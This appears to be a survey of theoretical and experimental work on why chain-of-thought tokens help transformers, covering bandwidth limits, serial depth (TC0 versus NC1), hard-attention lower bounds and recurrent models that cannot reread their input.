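Programmers usually design algorithms assuming that a program can read or write any memory cell directly. The standard model of this is the Word RAM, where each cell holds w bits and one step can fetch a cell by its address, add two numbers or compare them. The word length w is about log₂(n + t) for an input of length n and a program that runs for t steps. Running such a program on a Turing machine can take about t² steps, because the head has to move along the tape to every cell it needs.

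*Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows how a transformer can run an algorithm without first converting it to a Turing machine. Each time a memory cell changes, the transformer writes a block of tokens containing a marker, the cell's address in binary and the new value in binary, rather than copying its memory. To read a cell, it attends to the most recent block with a matching address and takes the value. Older values stay in the text, but the model doesn't use them.

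Their worked example has four-bit words and an instruction to add 1 to cell 3. The text already contains two blocks for cell 3, an early one with the value 5 and a later one with the value 7. The model reads the 7 and appends a new block with the value 8. It also appends a block for the program counter, the number that determines which instruction comes next, and then a marker for the end of the step. With separators, each block takes 11 tokens, so the whole step takes 23. In general, a step that changes K cells costs

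2Kw + 3K + 1 tokens.

With 16-bit words and two changed cells, each step takes 71 tokens, so a program of 1,000 steps takes 71,000. Multiplication, division and remainders take more, on the order of w² tokens for w-bit words, because the model works through them one bit at a time. For the other instructions, the number of tokens is about as low as it can be, since writing down a w-bit number with a fixed alphabet takes on the order of w tokens.

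In this construction, the model does the arithmetic before it writes any of the result. At the marker that ended the previous step, the layers find the current instruction, fetch the numbers it uses and compute the new values in full. The following positions read these values from the hidden vector at the marker and write them out token by token. The model still has to write them so that its lowest layers can look them up at later steps.

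Unlike the BAPO, this is a full description of a transformer, with limits on what each position can compute. It differs from an ordinary transformer in that its vectors get longer in proportion to w² as the problem grows, and its attention heads always pick exactly one position, the last of the best matches. Li and colleagues also give two versions with fixed-length vectors, but one feeds vectors as well as tokens back into the model, and the other adds a recurrent layer. They leave open whether a standard transformer of fixed width can do the same.

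### The least a model has to write

Tomlinson and colleagues studied how many intermediate tokens a BAPO with constant a and b needs to solve every instance of a given size. They proved that for majority, triplet matching and graph reachability, this number grows at least in proportion to the input size.

The proof extends the one for direct answers. The 68-bit example above used a 4-bit summary, one attended token, and 17 prefixes that differed in their number of ones. Suppose the BAPO now writes ten tokens, the last of which is the answer, and the cut stays in the same place. Every token it writes goes in the suffix. The prefix never changes, so the summary is the same at all ten steps, and any new information about the prefix has to come through attention.

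What the attention function selects at the second step depends on the first written token, which depends on the summary. Which summary two of the prefixes will share isn't known in advance, so the proof covers all 16 summaries. With 17 possible suffixes, there are 272 possible chains of 10 steps each, or 2,720 steps in total. At each step, the proof puts a masking token wherever the attention function would look, so a reserve of 2,720 zeros and 2,720 ones is enough. Adding the 17 positions that differ and the 17-bit suffix brings the input to 5,474 bits.

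Two of the 17 prefixes must share a summary. Suppose both are followed by the suffix that gives one input a majority and the other not. At the first step, the BAPO gets the same summary, suffix and attended token in both cases, so it writes the same token. The text after the cut is still identical, and so is the second token. This continues through all ten steps, so the BAPO gives the same answer to two inputs whose correct answers differ.

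For a chain of T tokens, the same construction works on 544T + 34 bits. A BAPO with these limits therefore needs more than about n/544 tokens for n bits, whatever tokens it writes. This bound depends heavily on the bandwidth. With a 7-bit summary it falls to roughly n/33,000, which is too small to rule anything out for a list of 200 bits. The theorem describes how the number of tokens needed grows with input length, assuming that bandwidth stays constant. If a model could pass on a reliable 10-bit count, it could decide majority on 1,000 bits without writing any intermediate tokens.

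Lower limits on running time also give lower limits on the number of reasoning tokens. One pass of a transformer over n tokens takes about n² operations. If every algorithm for a problem needs at least t(n) operations, a chain that solves it needs at least about t(n)/n² tokens, since running the transformer with a shorter chain would be a faster algorithm. Tomlinson and colleagues note that this limit is rarely useful in practice. Nobody has proved that problems like reachability need more than about n² operations.

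### Why one copy of the input seems to solve everything

In the original BAPO, a model can match the linear lower bounds by copying the input one token at a time and then answering. Each copying step requires attending to only one token. Once there are two copies, a 1-bit summary is enough to solve any yes-or-no problem, even one that no computer can solve, so n + 1 tokens always suffice.

Suppose the input in the 32-bit majority example is repeated after a divider. Wherever the input is cut, one side then contains a complete copy. If the cut falls after bit 16 of the first copy, the suffix contains the whole second copy, and the suffix oracle can compute the majority from it. If the cut falls inside the second copy, the prefix contains the whole first copy, so the prefix oracle can compute the majority and send it as one bit.

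The prefix oracle has unlimited computing power, but the early positions of a transformer run the same layers as the answer position and have the same limits. If the last position of the first copy could decide majority, the model could answer there, and the second copy would be unnecessary.

Tomlinson and colleagues close the loophole with a condition they call self-consistency. The summary of a text must itself be something that a BAPO of the same bandwidth can compute, for every way of cutting that text, and that BAPO has to use the same kind of summary. In symbols, there must be an attention function and a suffix oracle h′ such that

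f(x₁ … x_n) = h′(f(x₁ … x_k), G, x_(k+1) … x_n, k)

for every k, where G is again the set of tokens that cross.

Suppose the cut falls after bit 8 of the second copy. The prefix oracle is supposed to output the answer, so we can cut its own input again, after bit 16 of the first copy. Bits 9 to 16 appear only before this second cut, so the number of ones among them has to be passed across it, much as in the original problem. The condition must also apply to the summary's own summary, because otherwise a model could get around it by writing the input three times.

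This argument removes the trick but doesn't prove that copying is useless. Tomlinson and colleagues say only that the remaining problem appears to be as hard as the original. They also leave open how many tokens an arbitrary problem needs under the new condition. Problems that were easy before stay easy, although the constructions for comparing two strings now use two rounds of attention.

### Procedures that come close to the minimum

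With the loophole closed, proving an upper bound requires an actual procedure. The procedures that Tomlinson and colleagues give use no summary, so they meet the self-consistency condition automatically. The lower bounds hold with or without this condition. The table omits constant factors.

| Problem | Tokens proved necessary | Tokens proved sufficient | Attended tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
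| Majority of n bits | n | n log n | 2 |
| Triplet matching among n numbers | n | n | 2 |
| Reachability with n nodes and m edges | m | n² | 3 |
| Pointer chasing with κ hops | | κ | 1 |

To compute majority, the model keeps a running count and writes it out in binary after each input bit. Each digit of the new count depends on the same digit of the old count and either the input bit or a carry. For 1,000 bits, this takes about 10,000 tokens. The extra factor of log n comes from writing the count in binary, and Tomlinson and colleagues conjecture that it can't be avoided with a binary alphabet. A language model's vocabulary has single tokens for many whole numbers, so in practice about one token per input bit could be enough.

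Triplet matching becomes a series of pair matchings. Suppose the last number is −7 and the model has reached a 3. It writes 4, the number that would complete the triplet. At the next step it looks for a 4 in the input and writes 1 if it finds one and 0 if it doesn't. Once the 4 is in the text, the attention function has to look for only one number.

For reachability, the model searches the graph from the start node. Each time it moves to a new node, it writes a list of all n nodes, marking which it has visited and which are waiting. It may have to do this n times, so the search can take n² tokens. In a dense graph, where the number of edges m is about n², this matches the lower bound. Whether a sparse graph can be searched with about m + n tokens is an open question in this theoretical model.

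Pointer chasing needs far fewer intermediate tokens because most of the table is irrelevant once the model has identified which entries to read. In the other three problems, almost any part of the input might change the answer. Many math word problems probably resemble pointer chasing more than majority, since the text is short and each step of the solution uses a few quantities. This is a guess based on the structure of word problems, which none of these theorems covers.

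### Why parity needs many tokens but little bandwidth

The number of tokens needed depends on which limit one assumes. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) assume hard attention and a fixed number of layers and heads, but no limit on bandwidth as such. Under these assumptions, computing the parity of N bits requires a number of intermediate tokens proportional to N, whereas a BAPO can compute it directly with a 1-bit summary.

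The position a head reads can depend on the entire input, so the result does not follow simply from the fact that parity depends on every bit and each head reads only one position. For example, a single head can check whether N bits are all ones by attending to a zero if there is one. The answer also depends on every bit, but the check needs no intermediate tokens.

Amiri and colleagues prove a general theorem that separates the two cases. If a chain grows more slowly than the input, one can fix a small share of the input, say 10%, so that the output stays the same whatever the rest contains. For the all-ones question, fixing one bit to zero is enough. This can't be done for parity, because flipping any free bit changes the answer, or for majority, because the remaining 90% could be all zeros or all ones. Both therefore need linearly many tokens under hard attention.

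The proof again fixes some input bits to limit what the attention heads can read, so that each hidden vector depends on at most c input positions, where c doesn't grow with N. It then goes through the chain and fixes the bits that each written token depends on. For each token, this is at most c times the number of heads times the number of layers bits. If the chain is short, this determines every written token, including the answer, while most of the input is still free.

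The same theorem gives linear lower bounds for the median of N numbers and for the middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers. Listing the lower half of the numbers in order achieves the bound for the median. For the whole product, Amiri and colleagues found a procedure based on the Fourier transform that uses about N log N tokens, compared with about N² for the method taught in school. For reachability in graphs without cycles, the number of tokens needed is proportional to the length of the edge list in binary, and a breadth-first search achieves this bound.

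The BAPO, even in its self-consistent version, doesn't limit how many updates can happen in a row. It can therefore compute parity by passing a 1-bit summary along the text, with each position flipping the bit or leaving it alone. A transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to make these updates. So narrow bandwidth between positions can't explain the intermediate tokens that parity needs under hard attention. Limits on serial depth or on the kind of computation attention can do could explain them.

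Amiri and colleagues also proved that the content of the tokens matters. Under hard attention, a model can compute parity by writing N intermediate results before its answer, but not by writing any polynomial number of dots. Extra positions from which to read the input are therefore not enough for this task, and the model must also write down results it has computed.

Real transformers don't use hard attention, however, and under other models of attention a transformer can compute parity with no intermediate tokens. Amiri and colleagues defend their assumption partly by pointing out that heads in trained models often concentrate on a few positions. They also cite an explanation for why transformers have trouble learning parity on long inputs, which is that an answer that changes whenever any one bit flips requires very finely tuned weights. They leave open whether some more realistic model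 of attention allows chains that are both shorter than linear and learnable.

### Whether training finds these procedures

All the constructions above show that suitable weights exist. Li and colleagues state that they did not study whether a model could learn their construction from data. Training is even less likely to produce a simulation of a Turing machine, and nobody has suggested that language models solve problems by copying out a tape.

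Transformers can learn some of the simpler procedures when they are given the steps. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on parity for inputs of up to 500 bits, with a chain that gave the parity of the first bit, the first two bits, and so on. The models learned this at all lengths. They still succeeded when the chain gave only about every third parity, but not when it skipped more. With every third parity, each written token combines one earlier result with three new bits, so a model can take slightly larger steps but not much larger ones. For the median, leaving out every second number already caused some failures.

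In these experiments, the researchers worked out the intermediate steps themselves and put them in the training data, which is different from a model finding a good way to divide up a problem or choosing to use one it knows. Tomlinson and colleagues told GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, to count the ones in a list one bit at a time, with its separate internal reasoning switched off. Sometimes it did, but often it went straight to a total, which could be wrong, or refused to show the count. On triplet matching, where they asked it only to think step by step, it often computed the missing partner for each number, as in the proof. They suggest that explicit guidance, or training on such decompositions, would help most where the easy steps are less obvious or the model is more likely to take a shortcut.

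## Serial depth as a rival explanation

The better-known explanation of why intermediate tokens help is that they add serial depth, which is unrelated to storage. One pass through the layers allows only a bounded number of operations that each depend on the previous result, and every written token adds another pass. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call the total serial depth across passes the transformer's "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the number of tokens it writes.

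A layer consists of many smaller operations. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) breaks Google's Gemma 3 models down into operations on one or two numbers and limits how long a chain of them can be in a single pass. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the chain has at most 11,322 + 20 log₂ T operations when the text is T tokens long. Going from 1,024 tokens to 131,072 raises this limit from 11,522 to 11,662, so a longer problem gets hardly any more serial computation unless the model writes something. A trained model may use far less than these upper limits.

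### TC0, NC1 and P

The theory compares a transformer to a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each compute one bit from other bits. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Three classes of problems matter here:

- TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve at a constant depth, however long the input, with a number of gates bounded by a fixed power of the input length n. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT or majority, and each can take any number of inputs.
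- NC1 has the same limit on size, but its gates take at most two inputs and the depth can grow like log n.
- P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n.

Each class contains the one before it. Most theorists believe that NC1 is larger than TC0, but nobody had proved it by June 2026, when *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) listed strong lower bounds against TC0 as a central open problem. Most of the impossibility results in this section assume that NC1 is larger.

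A transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers directly can solve only problems in TC0 if its numbers have about log n bits. That is enough to store a position in the text or a count of its tokens.

### What each number of tokens makes possible

Assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ, Feng and colleagues proved that no such transformer can directly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length or solve systems of linear equations of every size. They used arithmetic modulo a prime so that every number is a single token. Their theorem holds even if the length of the hidden vector grows as any fixed power of n, and they note that n attention heads and a vector length proportional to n are enough to bring the entire input to the last position. So in this proof, direct answers are impossible because the model has too few layers to compute them, even when it has room to store the whole input.

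They also proved that a transformer with a vector of fixed length can write out correct solutions to arithmetic problems with only five layers, and to equations with four. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) show more generally what a transformer can compute with a given number of intermediate tokens.

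| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | Merrill and Sabharwal | Li, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | at most TC0 | at most TC0, or a smaller class if precision is fixed |
| About log n | at most what a computer can solve with log n bits of working memory | no more than the limit for none |
| About n | all regular languages, but at most the context-sensitive ones | all regular languages |
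| Any fixed power of n | exactly P | every problem with circuits of polynomial size, which includes all of P |

A logarithmic number of tokens adds so little because a circuit can check every possible chain at once. If the input has 1,000 tokens and the model writes ten binary tokens, there are only 1,024 possible chains. A separate part of the circuit can check each chain to see whether every token is the one the model would have written, and only the true chain passes. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a version of this proof in which checking all the chains adds just two layers of gates. With 1,000 binary tokens, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chains, far too many to check. The proof doesn't establish exactly how long a chain has to be before it starts to help.

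The positive results depend on some idealised assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal assume attention that averages equally over the best matches, a mask that hides even the current position, and a modified normalisation step. Li, Liu and colleagues fix the numerical precision and round after every addition, which is closer to real hardware, but their vector dimension grows like log n. They also get a class slightly larger than P because they allow a different transformer for each input length, with the circuit it has to simulate stored in its position information.

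### Small transformers on four tasks

Feng and colleagues tested their theory on small transformers with vectors of 256 numbers. For each task at each difficulty level, they made a million training examples, with the solution steps either included or removed.

| Task | Size of the problems |
|---|---|
| Evaluating an arithmetic expression | 4 to 6 operators |
| Solving linear equations | 3 to 5 variables |
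| Length of the longest increasing subsequence | 50 to 100 numbers |
| Edit distance (cheapest way to turn one string into another) | strings of 12 to 20 symbols on average |

Three-layer models trained with intermediate steps reached nearly perfect accuracy on all four tasks, even though a solution with five variables runs to about 500 tokens. Models with three to five layers that were trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60%. Adding layers usually raised their accuracy, and longer problems lowered it. A model trained with steps on expressions of up to 15 operators also did well on expressions with 16 to 18.

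The results are from 2023 and come from tiny models, so they are mainly of historical interest. They also don't isolate the effect of depth, because a model trained on the steps learns from hundreds of tokens per example, while one trained on answers alone learns from very few. The arithmetic solutions also restate much of the problem at each step, since the model carries out one operation and copies down the rest of the expression.

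Li, Liu and colleagues tried to control for the extra training signal. They trained some models to predict the partial results at the input positions, without letting them write the results down and read them back. When the task was to combine rearrangements of five objects, these models usually got about 20% of their predictions right, the same as guessing a number from one to five. Models that could read the partial results did far better, especially when they had few layers. To save computation, the researchers fed these models the correct earlier steps instead of letting them generate their own. Written steps also helped with adding numbers modulo 7, particularly for long inputs. That problem is in TC0, so the theoretical limit on depth can't explain this benefit.

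### Rearranging five objects and counting votes

The rearrangement task separates the two explanations better than arithmetic does. Five objects stand in a row, and each instruction lists which place to take the next object from. Here is an example from Li, Liu and colleagues with three instructions:

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| 2 3 1 4 5 | 2 3 1 4 5 |
| 1 2 4 3 5 | 2 3 4 1 5 |
| 5 4 3 2 1 | 5 1 4 3 2 |

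The second instruction swaps the third and fourth objects, and the last one reverses the row. Anyone following the list needs to remember only the current row. There are 5! = 120 possible rows, so 7 bits are enough however long the list is. A BAPO can solve the task with a 7-bit summary and no attended tokens, because the task is a regular language recognized by a 120-state automaton. *Budget-Constrained Embodied Perception* (2026) likewise argues that the task uses up rounds of computation, not memory.

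However, David Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem is as hard as any in NC1. If a transformer of fixed depth with log n bits of precision could solve it directly at every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. When the model writes the current row after each instruction, each pass only has to apply one instruction. The row already fits in the model's internal storage, so the intermediate tokens help by adding the depth the task needs.

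Majority, by contrast, needs almost no depth, because a single majority gate solves it. But the information that has to pass from the early positions to the later ones grows like log n, by the bound of Schnabel and colleagues. If the intermediate tokens keep a running count, each step needs only the last count and one more input bit, so the tokens relieve a limit on information flow.

| | Rearranging five objects | Majority of n bits |
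|---|---|---|
| Information the early part must pass on | 7 bits at any length | grows like log n |
| Fixed depth, log n bits of precision | impossible if TC0 and NC1 differ | one gate |
| Fixed depth, fixed precision | impossible | impossible |
| What the written steps provide | more passes | a count that is easy to fetch |

The second-to-last row complicates the contrast. Li, Liu and colleagues proved that with a fixed number of bits, a transformer of fixed depth is limited to AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates, so it can't count in inputs of arbitrary length. They give the example of Llama 2, whose 16-bit number format has nothing between 256 and 258, so it can't represent an exactly even average over 257 tokens. With fixed precision, a fixed-depth transformer also can't compute majority, and one could describe the failure as a lack of either depth or precision.

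Both columns describe what happens as inputs grow, which can differ greatly from what happens at a given length. Neighbouring instructions can be merged in pairs, then the results merged in pairs, and so on, so 1,024 instructions take only ten rounds and a 32-layer model doesn't have to fail at them. A majority question on 200 bits, cut in the middle, needs 7 bits of bandwidth, the same as the rearrangement task. If deployed models fail at majority because they can't pass on 7 bits reliably, they should fail at rearrangement for the same reason, whatever their depth. Schnabel and colleagues themselves say that a model with constant bandwidth may be unable to recognise infinitely many regular languages, because some have too many states.

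### Keeping the amount of information the same

A fairer test of depth would compare tasks whose running state has the same size. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this with small transformers trained from scratch. In each task, the model combines a list of elements into one of 60 possible results, so the running state takes 6 bits. One task uses A₅, the group of 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. As with all 120 rearrangements, the model cannot answer directly at every length if TC0 and NC1 differ. Another task is addition modulo 60, which is in TC0. A third uses the group A₄ × Z₅ and is also in TC0, but has a more complicated solution.

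The models that wrote the running result after each element got everything right on A₅, even on the longest lists, which had 128 elements. The direct-answer models had four layers, and He and colleagues trained them on the running result at every position, so they didn't lack training signal. On lists of 128 elements, they solved addition modulo 60 but scored no better than chance on A₅. This is good evidence for the depth account, since the two tasks need the same bandwidth. But the same models got only a quarter of the answers right on A₄ × Z₅, which fixed depth can handle in theory. He and colleagues attribute this to training failing to find the solution. The failure on A₅ could have the same cause, but the results from changing the number of layers count against that.

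| Layers | Elements of A₅ tracked correctly without writing |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

For a given number of layers, the limit stayed about the same regardless of the list's length, but doubling the layers roughly quadrupled the limit. It's hard to see how a limit on information flow would produce this pattern, because the state is 6 bits at every position.

He and colleagues also trained models to write only every k-th running result, so that each written token had to combine k elements. All of these models stayed at chance, and only those that wrote every result succeeded. This is weaker evidence for serial depth than it seems, because depth can't explain the failures at small k. A four-layer model could track about 30 elements without writing anything, so combining two per token should be easy for it. More likely, the models couldn't learn the bigger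 step without seeing the results in between. Amiri and colleagues had more success with parity, where models could skip two out of three results.

The paper also proves, again assuming TC0 and NC1 differ, that replacing the chain with anything that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as filler tokens or a second copy of the question, must reduce accuracy on A₅ to chance for long enough lists. These replacements add width but no depth, so rereading without writing down results isn't enough here, just as it wasn't for parity under hard attention.

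Results from full-sized models are harder to interpret. A study by He and colleagues gave models from the Qwen3 family the A₅ task in words, as a series of rotations of an object, with a list of what each rotation does to each of 60 orientations. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, got 62% right for four rotations after a full chain of thought. Without one, no model got more than 3% right for any number of rotations. But the models did equally badly on the two tasks in TC0, and four rotations are far too few to use up the layers of a model this size. Perhaps the models couldn't look up the right entries in such a long list without writing anything. On MATH-500, which contains 500 competition problems, replacing the chain with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points. That removes both the written results and the extra depth, so it doesn't show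 which of them the models needed.

### A wider channel between steps

Researchers can also widen the channel between passes without changing the number of passes. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained billion-parameter models that feed the last layer's hidden vector back into the first layer along with each written token. With T tokens and L layers, the longest chain of operations still grows as T × L, so the theoretical depth does not change.

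The models performed about as well as standard ones trained on 1.5 times as much text. When the new models processed the prompt two or three times before answering, they matched standard models trained on twice as much, but those extra passes do add depth. Feeding the vector back also improved accuracy over ordinary generation from the same weights on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In some cases the models wrote shorter solutions, as one would expect if written steps partly serve to carry information that could not otherwise get back to the first layer.

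This bandwidth differs from the one in the BAPO, which limits what later positions can gather from earlier ones through attention. It also isn't fully separate from depth, because a partial result that the model hasn't written down can now go through all the layers again. The useful depth may therefore increase even though the maximum doesn't. The experiment shows that the narrowness of the token hurts performance, but not that limited attention to the question does.

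### Why mathematics problems involve both

In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) compared direct answers with written solutions for three open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Written steps raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on GSM8K and MATH, and by 0 to 4.6 points on the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Direct answers also became less accurate as problems needed more sequential steps, while accuracy with written steps hardly changed.

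Kurtulush presents this as a serial-depth effect and calls written steps a "bandwidth bypass", drawing on the theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu. That theorem limits the width of a model at a given depth, so it involves both width and depth, and Kurtulush acknowledges that nothing can be concluded from it at realistic lengths. The classification of the benchmarks is also weakly supported. Kurtulush assigned each benchmark one type of computation and had another language model classify individual questions as a check. Agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against a target of 0.7 set in advance, and Kurtulush concludes that real benchmarks are mixtures. Calling GSM8K "P-complete", as hard as anything in P, is also a problem because the term describes how difficulty grows with input length, and GSM8K problems take only two to eight steps.

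Longer word problems usually have both more steps and more quantities. Suppose a school buys 14 boxes of 6 pencils, 9 pencils are broken, and 5 classes share the rest equally. The solution is 14 × 6 = 84, then 84 − 9 = 75, then 75 ÷ 5 = 15. The model has to do these three operations in order, which requires serial depth. It also has to find the right number in the question for each operation, and know that the 9 refers to pencils, not boxes. If a model gets the problem wrong when answering directly, it may have run out of layers or fetched the wrong number. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these failures, and adding a fourth step to the problem makes both more likely.

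The depth account also depends on rereading, because each additional pass needs something to compute on. In the construction by Li, Liu and colleagues, each written token is the output of one gate. Attention fetches the gate's two input values from the question or earlier tokens, and the feed-forward network combines them. Feng and colleagues rely on a similar operation that copies the content of the one earlier position that meets some condition. In Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation, the transformer writes one token per step of a Turing machine. It looks up what it needs from earlier steps instead of copying the tape, and much of their proof concerns making this lookup exact.

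The two accounts describe each step the same way and differ only on why the model couldn't have done all the work in one pass. Feng and colleagues also proved that a recurrent model of constant size can't solve their arithmetic or equation problems with the same written steps, even though each token it writes gives it another pass too. For these problems, depth isn't enough without the ability to look back at the text.

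## Comparisons with systems that cannot reread or that discard their notes

An ordinary transformer that writes intermediate tokens can attend to the question, attend to everything it has written so far, and run all its layers again for each new token. Some systems lack one of these abilities, and comparing them with ordinary transformers shows which tasks depend on the missing ability.

| System | Can reread the question | Can reread all its notes | Each note adds a pass |
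|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a chain of thought | yes | yes | yes |
| Recurrent model with a chain of thought | no | no | yes |
| Transformer that keeps the question but trims its notes | yes | no | yes |
| Transformer that feeds back vectors instead of tokens | yes | yes | yes |
| Transformer with fixed memory tokens | yes | yes | no |

A proof can compare systems that differ only in whether they can reread their input, or only in whether they keep their notes. Experiments are harder to interpret because trained models also differ in how easily they learn a task.

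### The index problem with written steps

A recurrent model gets another step of computation with each token it writes. But it computes each token from its fixed-size memory, so it can't recover anything about the input that the memory has lost.

In index lookup, for example, the model reads n bits and then has to output bit i. Suppose the list has 4 bits and the memory only 3, so that two different lists must leave the memory in the same state. Say these are 0110 and 0100, which differ in the third bit, and the model then reads the number 3. Its memory and the token it has just read are the same in both cases, so it writes the same first token and ends up with the same memory. The same is true at every later step, so however long the model reasons, it gives the same answer for both lists and is wrong on one of them.

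Wen, Dang and Lyu (2025), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, prove in this way that a recurrent model whose memory grows more slowly than n can't solve index on long inputs, whatever intermediate tokens it writes. They prove the same for three other tasks: outputting the token that followed a given token earlier in the text (associative recall), doing this when several tokens in a row identify the place, and deciding whether a given token occurs more than t times. A transformer of constant size can solve all four tasks directly. The impossibility proof covers Mamba, a widely used state-space model, and most other modern recurrent designs. It also covers transformers that keep only a fixed number of entries in their cache, because their memory of what they have read is bounded too.

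The difficulty again comes from the order of the input. If i came before a list of 1,000 bits, the model would need only about 11 bits of memory, 10 to count down from i as it read and one to store the answer. Repeating the whole input has the same effect, because the model has already read i when it reaches the second copy of the list. *Just read twice* (2024) proposes repeated reading to close the "recall gap" of recurrent language models.

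However, someone else has to supply the second copy, because a recurrent model, unlike a transformer, would have to remember the list to write it out. Problems with dependent lookups may also need more than two copies. In pointer chasing, a recurrent model with a small memory can always find the next entry in the next copy, so κ copies are enough for κ hops. The table's order may let it follow several hops in one reading, but in the worst case every hop points to an earlier entry.

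### What intermediate tokens add to a recurrent model

Intermediate tokens do help recurrent models with other problems. Wen and colleagues prove that a recurrent model with about log n bits of memory can solve some problems with intermediate tokens that it can't solve without them. The proof assumes, as most theorists believe, that some problems solvable with a modest amount of memory have no small circuits.

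A chain of thought gives a recurrent model extra power by letting it run for longer. When the model answers directly, its final step is a small circuit applied to its memory. With a chain of thought, it can apply that circuit repeatedly, which lets it simulate a Turing machine that uses about log n cells of tape and runs for a number of steps polynomial in n. This helps with problems whose essential data fit in the memory but which take many steps to solve.

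Hsu cites a 1992 result that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine if its hidden state grows in proportion to the tape and it writes tokens in proportion to the running time. So intermediate tokens can make up for a lack of computing steps in a recurrent model, but not for a lack of memory.

Wen and colleagues let the model write any tokens, so their impossibility results are broader than the earlier one by Feng and colleagues, which covered only solutions in a fixed format. They also prove that recurrent models have no corresponding advantage over transformers, because a transformer with intermediate tokens can reproduce whatever a recurrent model does with them. The transformer simulates the circuit for each recurrent step one gate at a time, which takes more tokens in proportion to the circuit's size.

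### Deciding whether a graph is a tree

Index and associative recall are lookup tasks by design. Wen and colleagues also study a problem that isn't explicitly about retrieval. The model receives a list of the edges of a graph with n nodes and has to decide whether the graph is a tree, meaning that exactly one path connects each pair of nodes.

The proof encodes a string of bits in the graph. For example, the string 0110 uses six nodes. Nodes 1 to 4 each represent one bit and have an edge to node 5 if the bit is 0, or to node 6 if it is 1. The first four edges are therefore 1–5, 2–6, 3–6 and 4–5, which form two separate stars. One more edge then joins two neighbouring nodes.

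| Last edge | The two bits | Result | Tree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 and 1 | joins the two stars | yes |
| 2–3 | 1 and 1 | makes a loop through node 6 and leaves the stars apart | no |
| 3–4 | 1 and 0 | joins the two stars | yes |

The graph is a tree exactly when the two bits differ. After the model has read the first four edges, the last edge could still be any of three, so the model's memory has to determine the right answer for each of them. That takes 3 bits here and n − 3 bits in general. As with index, anything the model writes after the last edge depends only on its memory and that edge.

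A transformer can solve the problem by walking around the graph and writing down each node it visits. For the graph with last edge 1–2, the walk from node 1 is 1, 5, 4, 5, 1, 2, 6, 3, 6, 2, 1. It crosses each of the five edges twice, so it has 11 entries. With 2–3 as the last edge, the walk is only 1, 5, 4, 5, 1, and its length shows that it never reached the other star. To choose each step, the transformer searches the input for the next edge containing the node it has just written.

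This is the clearest example so far of the rereading described in the storage argument. The model bases each search on what it has already written, and each search returns one edge. The number of written tokens grows in proportion to n, while the transformer's size stays constant.

### Two ways to let a recurrent model look back

Wen and colleagues then give the recurrent model a way to look back at its input. In one version, the model writes a search pattern between two special markers, and an ordinary program runs it over the whole text and appends the first match. For the index problem, the pattern skips i − 1 tokens and returns the next one. With this search, a recurrent model with about log n bits of memory can solve all four lookup problems using a constant number of intermediate tokens, and the tree problem using about n log n tokens.

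It can also simulate any polynomial-time computation. To do this, it keeps a log of memory writes like the one described earlier for transformers, but uses the search tool instead of attention to find the latest entry for a cell.

In an earlier version of *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) prove that a search tool that only does associative recall is not flexible enough to solve the index task. They fill every second place in the list with the same special token. If the model looks up what follows any other token, the tool always returns the special token, which the model could have predicted. If the model looks up what follows the special token, the tool always returns the same early entry. The tool therefore provides almost no information about the list.

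The other fix is to add a single transformer layer on top of the recurrent ones. This hybrid can solve the four lookup problems with no intermediate tokens, the tree problem with about n log n tokens, and any polynomial-time problem with enough tokens. The earlier result that linear layers in a hybrid couldn't replace a missing layer of full attention applied to models that answer directly. One layer of attention can be enough when the model can write down its results and search again.

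Both repairs let the recurrent model go back to the text without enlarging its memory, and that is enough to close the gap between what recurrent models and transformers can compute. For these tasks, then, recurrent models lack only the ability to reread. But the proofs only show what a model with suitable weights could do. Wen and colleagues note that no training data exists for their search tool, and they don't present it as a practical method.

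Most builders of large models have kept some attention layers. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) observed that every leading language model still used self-attention, and that hybrids only alternated it with other layers. Purely recurrent designs have also grown, and *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes multi-layer state-space models as running at scales comparable to transformer-based language models.

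### Small models on graphs and larger ones on paragraphs

Wen and colleagues tested their theory by training small models on the tree problem, with graphs of 16, 32 and 64 nodes. They compared Mamba, a transformer with the design of Meta's LLaMA, and Mamba with one transformer layer added. Each came in three sizes, roughly 0.5, 1 and 2 million parameters, and was trained on at least a million examples. They measured accuracy on 5,000 new graphs and counted an example as half right if the model never reached an answer.

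| | Mamba | Transformer | Mamba with one transformer layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | fails to learn the task | fails to learn the task | |
| Writes the walk | accuracy falls sharply as graphs grow | better than Mamba throughout | about as good as the transformer |
| Writes search queries and gets the results | nearly perfect | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |

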